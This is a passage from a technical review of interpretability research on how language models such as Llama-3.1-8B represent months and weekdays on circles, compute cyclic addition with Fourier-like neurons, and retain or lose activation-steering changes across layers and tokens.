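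In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points, but replacing random heads in the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average. In OLMo 1B, the drops were 81 and 58 points. In OLMoE, the five heads changed accuracy by only 2 points, and heads that attend to the previous token mattered most. The experiment shows that an attention pattern is a poor guide to which heads a model needs. It does not show that these models lack successor heads, because Xu did not select heads by their effect on "Monday".

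### Ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests how Llama-3.1-8B adds an offset to a month, a weekday or an hour on a 24-hour clock, with ordinary additions such as "6+8=" for comparison. For offsets up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the questions about months, 92 per cent about weekdays and 97 per cent about hours.

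The model's errors came from questions that cross the end of the cycle. With the months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12. That covers 66 of the 144 questions, so an overall score of 82 per cent means it got only about two thirds of the other 78 right.

To find where the model combines the month with the offset, the team looked at the residual stream at the last token of the question. They trained a search procedure to find a few dimensions that carry a single quantity, such as the starting month. If the dimensions carry the starting month, copying their contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October.

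Just before the MLP block in layer 18, replacing either the starting value or the offset in this way gave the predicted result in more than 90 per cent of tests on all three cyclic tasks. Just after that block, replacing the starting month worked far less often, but the team could now replace the answer. The answer to ordinary additions also emerged at this block.

The similarity suggested that the model might use the same method for all four tasks, so the team copied results from one task to another. They inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months and expected the answer February, since 14 is 2 more than 12. Such transfers produced the predicted month about as often as the model correctly answers month questions with sums in the same range. The success rate was at least 40 per cent for each cyclic task.

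In the reverse transfer, which is even more informative, the team copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition, and the model tended to answer 14. Such transfers produced the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They never made the name of a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a month circle.

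This experiment also helps explain the model's errors. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but 63 per cent of the transfers from questions it had answered incorrectly produced the right sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

The sum itself has a circular representation. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary additions to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle on a circle, for every period up to 150. With a period of 10, for example, the sums 4, 14 and 24 share an angle. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to months, weekdays and hours, they again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat after 12, weekdays after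 7 and hours after 24.

Changing the angles changed the answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. The changes had the intended effect on average over many prompts, but only after the team made the signal ten times stronger. The method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January", so other information must also influence the answer.

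Only 28 of the neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent, do most of the adding. The team chose them because a large part of each neuron's output falls within the dimensions that carry the sum. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, with offsets up to one full cycle. (The baselines differ slightly from the scores above.)

| Task | No change | 28 neurons switched off | All other neurons in the block switched off |
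|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Ordinary addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

As the sum increases, the activity of each neuron rises and falls with one of the six periods, and its output goes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of all neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the angle of the sum. Many neurons multiply a signal that depends mainly on the starting value by one that depends mainly on the offset, which is the same kind of product that the angle-addition formulas in the small transformers require.

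Neurons with short periods make the answer more precise. Two of the neurons have a period of 2 and indicate whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

### August plus six, from start to finish

At the token "August", the activation lies on the month circle, and the model can obtain the number 8 from it. By about layer 15, the offset 6 has reached the last token of the question. The starting month reaches that token later, probably through an attention head in layer 18. That layer's MLP block then combines the two numbers on several circles at once. The angles below are ideal values that the neurons only approximate.

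| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 6 | Angle for the sum | Sums with this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, … |
| 12 (if the model used the month circle) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 2, 14, 26, … |

Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish 14, which corresponds to February, from 4 (April) or 24 (December), so the model also needs some information about the tens. A circle with period 20 would provide it, and Feucht and colleagues included periods of 20 and 50 when they steered the answers about months.

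After layer 18, the model converts 14 into February, but nobody has yet worked out how. Using probes, the team did not reliably find the answer on a month circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum. But they found the circle throughout the network at the token for the starting month.

The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, but it is unclear how it numbers them. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into additions, the numbers were 4 higher than they would be if Monday were 1, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They suggest this may be because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they do not claim to understand how the model numbers them.

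### What the results count against

The results are strong evidence that this model does not answer these questions by rotating around the month circle. Most directly, the model keeps 3 and 15 distinct at the point where a rotation would have made them identical. The late appearance of the circle also fits this conclusion, though a probe can miss a circle that is there.

The errors at the end of the year are weaker evidence. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, including at least 77 of the 78 that cross the end of the year. That experiment used an earlier version of the model and a different prompt, and its scoring compared only month names. How hard it is for the model to wrap around evidently depends on such details.

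The two teams' main results are compatible because the month circle can supply the starting value while the addition takes place elsewhere. If a researcher moves the starting point on the circle from August to October, later layers can read 10 instead of 8 from it, and the answer changes accordingly.

Llama-3.1-8B adds angles much as the small transformers do, but on circles that suit decimal numbers, so the results don't count against circular computation in general. The month circle can come from word statistics, but the experiments with the 28 neurons show that the number circles take part in the calculation.

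It is still unclear how general this is. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only forward offsets, so "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" might work differently. Given Xu's comparison, other models may not share the mechanism. No newer result has restored support for the idea that models compute by rotating around the weekday circle, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, separately question whether the points between two days mean anything.

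### Adding angles and integrating a velocity

Even if Llama had rotated the August point by 180 degrees in layer 18, it would not have been integrating a velocity. Suppose a ring attractor that represents the twelve months starts at August and receives a velocity input of 30 degrees per second. Its state reaches September after one second and February after six. If the input stops after three seconds, the state stays at November, and a later input moves it on from there.

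In Llama, the 8 and the 6 are both present before the MLP block, and their sum, 14, is present after it. The model doesn't pass through the numbers in between, so adding six takes no longer than adding one. The 6 is a second number to add, not a rate. Swapping *a* and *b* in the angle-addition formulas makes no difference, whereas a stored heading and a velocity are different kinds of quantity.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), one-layer transformers learned modular sums of up to five numbers. Each update of a running total takes another layer, so even with five numbers, these networks have to combine them directly instead of integrating them one at a time.

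Unlike an error in a ring attractor's angle, an error in Llama's sum also doesn't automatically carry over to the next calculation. A new question about a different month starts from that month's token, so the earlier error matters only if the new calculation uses the wrong answer or the activations cached with it.

A language model would come closer to moving around the circle if it wrote out "September, October, November" and so on until it had counted six months. A successor head might compute each step.

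## Is the weekday circle continuous or seven separate states?

A plot of weekday activations shows seven clusters, and a researcher who draws a circle through them assumes that the representation continues between them. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, uncertainty about which of the two days is meant, or nothing. This matters when comparing weekday representations with head-direction cells, because a continuous ring attractor can hold any angle, while a ring of discrete attractors can hold only a few.

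### What continuity requires

Gupta and colleagues set two conditions for calling the circle continuous. Intermediate activations must occur naturally, and they must affect later behaviour as intermediate values would. The first condition is needed because a researcher can write any vector into a model and get some output, which proves little if the model never produces a similar vector itself. The second is needed because natural activations might fall between two days only through random variation that has no effect on later layers.

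The gerbil mothers' stored heading meets both conditions, because it takes intermediate values whenever a mother turns, and any error in it shifts her path home.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence for both answers. In their first plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, as expected if the circle represents continuous time. The plot does not show whether the model uses these shifts. The team also moved activations to 100 different angles, but they recorded only the highest-scoring answer, which is one of the seven days whatever the angle represents.

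### Smooth steering near the output

The main evidence for continuity comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activations at layer 28 of 32. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

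They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists, *p* and *q*, is:

distance = √(½ Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)²)

The days lie in calendar order on this curve too, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to the neighbours of its chosen day.

Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances between activations with distances along the output curve. They also steered the model from one value to another through 50 points, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each point, they measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output curve, and they called the sum of these distances the "energy". A low energy means the outputs resemble those the model gives without steering.

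| Concept | Correlation, distances along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distances | Energy, steering along the curve | Energy, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

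The team also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

These results show that the order of the days matters for steering, but they are weaker evidence about the gaps between days. The correlations include points in those gaps, but these points come from the two fitted curves. Any two evenly spaced loops with the days in the same order would give a correlation close to 1.

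The energy scores have a similar weakness. On an ideal circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre, while a line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 away. The straight and curved routes therefore differ most for distant days, where the curve has the advantage of passing through the days in between. It would have the same advantage if the days were seven separate states arranged in a circle. Steering along the curve also changed only the 64 fitted dimensions, while straight-line steering overwrote the whole activation vector, which may explain some of the gap in scores.

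Goodfire, the company behind the research, itself describes the model's outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

### Steps when the steering starts early

Gupta and colleagues built their curve in the same way but steered at the weekday in layer 2. They used 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the response at the full stop. As they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. This contrast grew at later layers, so it does not arise only when the model converts its final activation into probabilities.

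They also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each coordinate of a later activation responds to a tiny change in each coordinate of an earlier one. They calculated it from layer 2 to layer 28 at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama-3.1-8B, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the zones of low sensitivity extended outwards from the circle like spokes.

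The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them, for points on the circle.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the circle's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

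The effect is large only along the circle, and in GPT-2 XL it is weak even there.

The steps arise partly, but not entirely, because the vocabulary has seven weekday names. The choice of sentences limits this effect, since weekday names receive only 2 per cent of the probability at the full stop, compared with 74 per cent when the model has to answer a weekday question. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output before calculating the probabilities, the signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens.

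### Why late steering can look smooth

At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output, so a change in the activation translates fairly directly into scores for the seven days. Suppose Monday's score starts 3 points above Tuesday's and steadily falls to 3 points below it. At five evenly spaced steps along the way, Monday's share of their combined probability is 95, 82, 50, 18 and 5 per cent. This transition is smooth even if the model represents nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

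A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can exaggerate small differences. As an illustration, let *x* be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose that each layer applies this rule:

new x = 3x² − 2x³

The rule leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other position towards the nearer day. After three layers, the positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.003, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.997. Each layer's rule is smooth, but the three layers together produce something close to a step.

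The two experiments also act on different information. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, steered three models on questions about months, weekdays and clock times. Changing the starting value at its own token worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the answer at the last token worked in roughly the last third, where the angle between two activations increasingly reflects how similar the predicted next words are. Layer 2 therefore contains the day the model has read, while layer 28 contains the day it is about to write.

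Gupta and colleagues found the same division when they repeated their experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at the weekday token produced the right answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and reached 83 per cent at layer 31. Early steering again produced steps, and late steering produced a smooth change. The different wording of the original prompts therefore cannot explain the disagreement. However, the early and late steering differed in both layer and token position, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the number of layers left after steering.

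### Do time of day, doubt or ordinary text fill the gaps?

If the circle represents continuous time, each hour should take up about 2 degrees, and the activation should move about 25 degrees between noon and midnight. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that each named one of the seven days and one of 22 clock hours. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but naming an hour shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees.

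The shifts went in the direction Engels and colleagues reported, towards the previous day for early hours and the next day for late ones. But phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour mainly in a separate direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday circle.

The team then checked whether the small shifts affect what the model predicts. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. If positions between two days on the circle represent times of day, moving the activation halfway to the next day should change the predicted time by 12 hours. It changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift in the direction that separates "early" from "late", with its component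 along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model can therefore use the activation at the weekday token to predict the hour, but it does not use the position on the circle to do so.

The gaps could also represent doubt between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts with five levels of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the full stop. As the prompts became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. When both days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when one day was certain, but their angle from the nearest spoke was no larger. Averaging all the activations could still have produced a point in the gap, because the average of two clusters lies between them.

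The result was similar when the prompts used percentages, odds or other wordings, but it is clear only for days two or three apart. The question is about the gap between adjacent days, and their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty has its own dimension. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days and grouped the activations by the number added. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles stacked roughly into a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle still passed through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out for larger numbers.

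Ordinary text might fill the gaps between days with something that nobody has thought to test. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analysed the remaining 32,799. The gaps at first seemed far from empty, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

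Most of this scatter was common to all seven days. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. When the team replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared.

This subtraction reveals which day the model has read, but it assumes that later layers can also separate the day from the effect of the context. The selection of excerpts also favours separate clusters, because every excerpt ends in one of seven tokens. The search would have missed any intermediate activation produced by a phrase without a weekday name, such as a description of the night between two days.

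### Seven wells or only seven steps?

On a ring of discrete attractors, the state drifts to a few preferred angles, gets stuck during slow turns and moves unevenly during faster ones. The weekday results most resemble the uneven movement, because equal steps around the circle have unequal effects. The contrast also grows from layer to layer, which looks like a state settling into discrete attractors.

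But each point on the circle in this experiment comes from a separate run of the model, and no run starts from the state that the previous one reached. The activation therefore cannot drift during a delay or get stuck during a slow rotation. Even if the activation did settle from layer to layer, each layer would apply a different update rule.

Low sensitivity doesn't prove there is a basin either. Later layers might respond weakly to a small displacement of Monday without removing it, just as a program can round a number for printing but keep the unrounded value in memory. The ratios are also relative, so a value of 3.71 means that changes along the circle have less effect at the days than between them, but they may still have some effect there. To look for a basin, a researcher could push the activation 10 degrees away from Monday at layer 2 and follow the angle at the same token through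 the later layers. The model is correcting the stored day if the displacement shrinks, but if it stays at 10 degrees while the output hardly changes, the output is just insensitive to the error.

Gupta and colleagues say they do not know what causes the zones of low sensitivity or whether such zones reliably mark natural activations. The result might also depend on the choice of curve, because seven averages do not determine the path between them, and a different curve might cross regions of lower sensitivity. The time-of-day test is stronger evidence against continuity because it compares a specific prediction of 12 hours with a measured change of about a minute, but it rules out only time of day as the meaning of positions between weekdays.

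Separate states may also be unusually easy to find for weekdays, because there are only seven weekdays. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for later research.

### Concepts with real values in between

Wurgaft and colleagues studied one continuous quantity, although not in a language model. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley. The car's position can take any value in its range, and activations recorded over 100 runs fell all along the curve that represents position, so intermediate states occurred naturally. When they steered the network from one position to another along this curve, the car in the generated frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Both conditions for continuity seem to hold in this case.

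In the closest experiment on language models, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*) steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 along curves for colour, temperature, age and calendar years. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning", and for colour, the probabilities of seven colour names. The outputs changed smoothly and predictably. The prompts covered 150 temperatures and 99 ages, so the text also contained many intermediate values.

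But Bhalla and colleagues found an equally smooth change from Wednesday to Thursday. Either the weekday circle is continuous, or steering at this depth produces smooth changes even for discrete concepts. Steering at early layers produces steps, which makes the second explanation more likely.

The way people write a quantity can also create steps. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between the representations of numbers in six models. The distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, with an extra gap between 9 and 10 and a larger one between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. There was no comparable gap at 15 or 150, or between cold and hot temperatures at about 22 °C. So if early steering along a curve for numbers produced a step at 10, the extra digit might be the cause, rather than a separate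 state.

Colour poses a different difficulty, because a point halfway between red and yellow in a model may not correspond to the orange that people see between them. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared models' representations of colour names with a colour space based on human perception. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, everyday and figurative names mostly scored between 0 and 0.2, and the scores fell towards the output.

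Temperature would be a better subject for an early-layer test. A researcher could steer the activation for 12 degrees halfway towards the one for 18 and compare the model's response with its response to 15. Weekdays do not allow this check, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

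## What stability implies for steering and how long it lasts

Suppose a researcher moves a model's activation at the word "Monday" to the point for Wednesday, and does so only once. The change has to survive the later layers at that token to affect the next word, and it has to reach later tokens to affect the rest of the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how long steering lasts separately across layers and across tokens.

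The theory of ring attractors makes a clear prediction about such a push, but only under conditions that a transformer may not meet.

### Four premises

The prediction rests on four premises:

1. Later computation reads the concept from its position on the ring.
2. Pushes off the ring shrink.
3. Pushes along the ring neither shrink nor grow.
4. The network passes the state on and does not recompute it.

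If all four are true, a single push along the ring changes the model's behaviour until another input moves the state, while the effect of a push off the ring soon fades. The fly's compass neurons behaved this way after the laser stopped.

If the first premise is false, a push can last and still have no effect. For weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, the premise seems to hold at the weekday token in early layers but not by layer 22.

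The second premise matters because most steering vectors move the state in a straight line, while the ring is curved. On a circle of radius 1, pushing the point for Monday by 0.9 at right angles to its radius moves it 42 degrees around the circle but also leaves it about a third too far from the centre. A ring attractor would remove the extra distance and keep the 42 degrees. If pushes off the ring do not shrink, the extra distance remains and may have side effects in later layers.

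If the third premise is false, the ring may have wells. With seven evenly spaced wells, the state returns to where it started after a push of less than about 26 degrees, but after the 42-degree push it continues to 51 degrees and settles at Tuesday. To change the day permanently, a researcher would only have to push the state past the midpoint between two days.

The fourth premise fails if the model recomputes the value from the text, because the new result replaces the steered one, however stable the ring was. The line-length counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work this way. To make a change to such a value last, a researcher has to change the information that the model reads or steer again at every token.

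| Mechanism | Small push along the ring | Push of a whole day along the ring | Push off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ring | Lasts at its original size | Lasts | Fades |
| Separate wells | Fades | Lasts | Fades |
| Recomputation from context | Lasts until the model recomputes the value | Lasts until the model recomputes the value | Lasts until the model recomputes the value |
| No attractor | May last, fade or grow | May last, fade or grow | No more likely to fade than a push along the ring |

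The same model can fit one row across layers and another across tokens. For example, it might have wells from layer to layer but recompute the day at each new token.

### A push from layer 2 to layer 28

Layer 28 comes 26 layers after layer 2. If every layer multiplies a push by the same factor, small differences in that factor have large effects:

0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06    1.0²⁶ = 1    1.05²⁶ ≈ 3.6

With a factor of 0.9, about 6 per cent of the push is left at layer 28. With 1.0, all of it is left, and with 1.05 it has grown to about 3.6 times its original size. A neutral ring needs a factor very close to 1 along the ring and a smaller one in every other direction.

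The factor depends on how a layer responds to the push. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a small push δ becomes:

new push = δ + Jδ

Here *J* is the Jacobian of the layer's output. If Jδ = λδ, the layer multiplies the push δ by 1 + λ. When λ is zero, the push passes through unchanged. A factor of 0.9 means λ is −0.1, so the layer adds a small correction that opposes the push.

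The size of a push also has to be compared with the size of the vector it changes. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow from layer to layer. If the vector grew by 5 per cent per layer, a push with a factor of 1.0 would shrink to 28 per cent of its original relative size by layer 28. Attention and MLP blocks normalize the length of their input, so the angle of a push usually matters more than its length. In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) split each MLP block's output into a part that turns the residual vector and a part that changes its length. Across their models, keeping only the turning part raised the prediction loss by 0.07 to 1.72, while keeping only the length-changing part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96.

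Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured λ in Llama 3.1 8B. They had noticed that a layer's output often points partly against the output of the layer just before it. The two outputs had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, all except GPT-2 and Phi, and mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent.

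Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by scaling one layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often produced a similar one in its place, especially early in the network.

They then calculated λ in the next layer for each of the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output. In pairs of layers with the correction, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5, which correspond to factors of 0 and 1.5, so the next layer erased some directions and amplified others by half. In pairs without the correction, the values clustered around 0. No push could keep a factor of 1.5 from layer 2 to layer 28, because the push would grow about 38,000-fold. The factor must therefore vary a lot between layers, and a single layer with a factor near 0 is enough to erase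 a push in its original direction.

The calculation tracks only how much of a push remains in the same direction. A layer can remove the push from that direction and write the same information in another, as a ring attractor does when it rotates a bump. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the corrections may explain why steering sometimes needs up to ten times a feature's highest natural activation. They found that the correction begins to weaken once the previous layer's output is more than doubled. They also propose steering along directions that the next layer does not oppose, but they didn't test this.

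### Do displaced activations return?

Fernando and Guitchounts moved activations by much larger amounts. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced its activations at one layer with points from a grid. The grid covered the plane spanned by the two directions in which activations vary most. They then followed each displaced activation for about six layers.

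After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return to their normal path. After displacements at layers 0 and 31, they often ended up far from it. In a later, shorter version of the paper, Fernando and Guitchounts instead report that activations were pulled back towards the original state at layers 0 and 7 but flowed towards other places at later layers. They call this result preliminary. The two versions agree about layer 7 and the end of the network, but disagree about layer 0 and the middle.

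The activations returned to one path for one sentence, as they would with a single resting state, so even a reliable return would not be evidence of a ring. Attention could also have rebuilt the normal activation from other tokens. Each grid point specified only two dimensions, so the replacement erased nearly everything else in the activation and was a poor model of a small push.

Research on activation plateaus uses gentler changes. In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel reported that natural activations in GPT-2 sit at the centre of a plateau, where a disturbance affects the output less than expected. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues then studied the edges of these plateaus. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two different prompts, moved from one activation to the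 other in 50 steps and recorded the activation after the last layer.

For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the mist and dust prompts share one stable region, while the two house prompts lie in different ones. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. In randomly initialized models, the output changed almost in proportion to the input. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

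To follow the disturbance through GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) measured at every layer how close the mixed activation was to each of the two original ones. The plateaus became flatter and the jump steeper with each layer. Most of the mixed activations moved towards one of the two originals, as they would if each original lay in its own well.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. They first fixed the output of every attention block at its average over all the mixing steps, so that attention could no longer respond to the change, and the plateaus remained. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. A model that restored the right value by looking it up again in earlier tokens would need its attention blocks to respond, so the result favours wells over recomputation, at least from layer to layer.

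These distances are relative, so a push can seem to fade even though no layer removes any of it. Suppose a push keeps a length of 1 while the gap between the two original activations grows from 5 at an early layer to 20 at a later one. The push covers a fifth of the gap at first and only a twentieth later. The relative size may still be what matters for the model's behaviour, as it was in the recurrent networks that amplified both errors and the distances between states. But a neutral direction whose endpoints move apart is a different mechanism from a well.

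Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether all directions are equally protected. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 by a chosen angle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the maximum effect for the less responsive one. They then looked for the angle at which the effect passed this threshold, first for each direction alone and then for mixtures of the two.

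Some of the directions stood for concepts such as gender, wealth or a programming language. Let *a* and *b* be the parts of a push along two such directions, and let A and B be the sizes needed along each direction alone. The threshold for mixtures followed this curve:

(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

If *p* is 2, only the overall size of the push matters once each direction has its own scale. A larger *p* means mixtures need a bigger push than pure directions. The median *p* was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30 for concept directions. All six models tested had values above 2 for concept directions.

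With *p* at 2.30, an equal mixture of two concepts has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect, compared with 41 per cent if each concept had a fully separate threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect that their concept directions only approximate the model's real ones, which would make *p* look too low. They interpret the result as error correction that lets real features through and suppresses mixtures. They also consider that the plateaus could come from broad basins of attraction, or that the layers could return slightly disturbed activations to the surface on which natural activations lie.

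The last of these would support the second premise, that pushes off the ring shrink. However, a plateau around each natural activation would also absorb small pushes between neighbouring values, and a neutral ring should preserve those pushes. In the weekday experiments, the output likewise responded least at the seven days. The layer evidence therefore fits wells better than a neutral ring, although most of it comes from whole prompts rather than from a known circle.

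Mudarisov and colleagues approach the question theoretically, treating the direction of the residual vector as a point on a sphere that attention and the MLP block both move. A critical direction is a fixed point of this combined movement, and its eigenvalues show whether it is an attractor.

Mudarisov and colleagues searched for such directions in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models and found 140 candidates. Eight looked like attractors, 16 repelled nearby states in every direction, and 116 were like saddles, where some pushes shrink and others grow. The search found no neutral cases. But the candidates were only approximately critical, and the researchers warn that these labels do not establish stability.

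The labels would also miss a slightly imperfect ring, where one eigenvalue is close to zero. The point would be labeled an attractor if that eigenvalue is −0.001 and a saddle if it is +0.001. A search for rings would have to compare the sizes of the eigenvalues as well as their signs.

### Carrying a push to later tokens

A steering change to the residual stream at one token carries through to later layers unless a layer removes it. It can affect later tokens only through the key-value cache or by changing the text the model writes.

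A change to a cached vector stays the same size because the vector is fixed, but its influence on later tokens can fade as the context grows. If a later token spread its attention evenly, the altered token would supply a fiftieth of the average over 50 tokens and a five-hundredth over 500. An attention head that attends specifically to the altered token would avoid this dilution.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by steering at every token. But then success reveals little about persistence. Suppose that each token receives a push of size *d* and that a fraction *f* of the existing push carries over to the next token. After *n* tokens, the total is:

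d(1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹)

If steering adds *d* at every token and nothing carries over, the total is always *d*. If 90 per cent carries over from each token to the next, the total levels off at 10*d*, and if everything carries over, it grows by *d* at every token. Steering can work in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a single push, whose size after *n* more tokens is *d* × *f*ⁿ, where *f* is the fraction that carries over.

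Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that such accumulation makes ordinary steering unstable, and they steer only once. They collected prompts whose example solutions included step-by-step reasoning, and matching prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They used the average difference between the two sets to make steering vectors for the keys and values. After the model had processed a new question, but before it answered, they added these vectors to the cached keys and values of one token at every layer.

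The experiments covered six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. When the models always chose the most probable token, the single change gave higher accuracy than no steering in 20 of the 24 combinations and higher accuracy than conventional activation steering in 19. Many of the differences were small, and on grade-school mathematics problems each kind of steering was more accurate for three of the six models.

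One change can thus affect a whole answer, but this is weak evidence that the model carries a steered state from token to token, because the altered entry stays in the cache and the model can read it again at every later token. Belitsky and colleagues also changed all layers, whereas a push to the residual stream at one layer affects only the layers above it. If the change only made the model begin with a first step of reasoning, that text would also encourage a second step.

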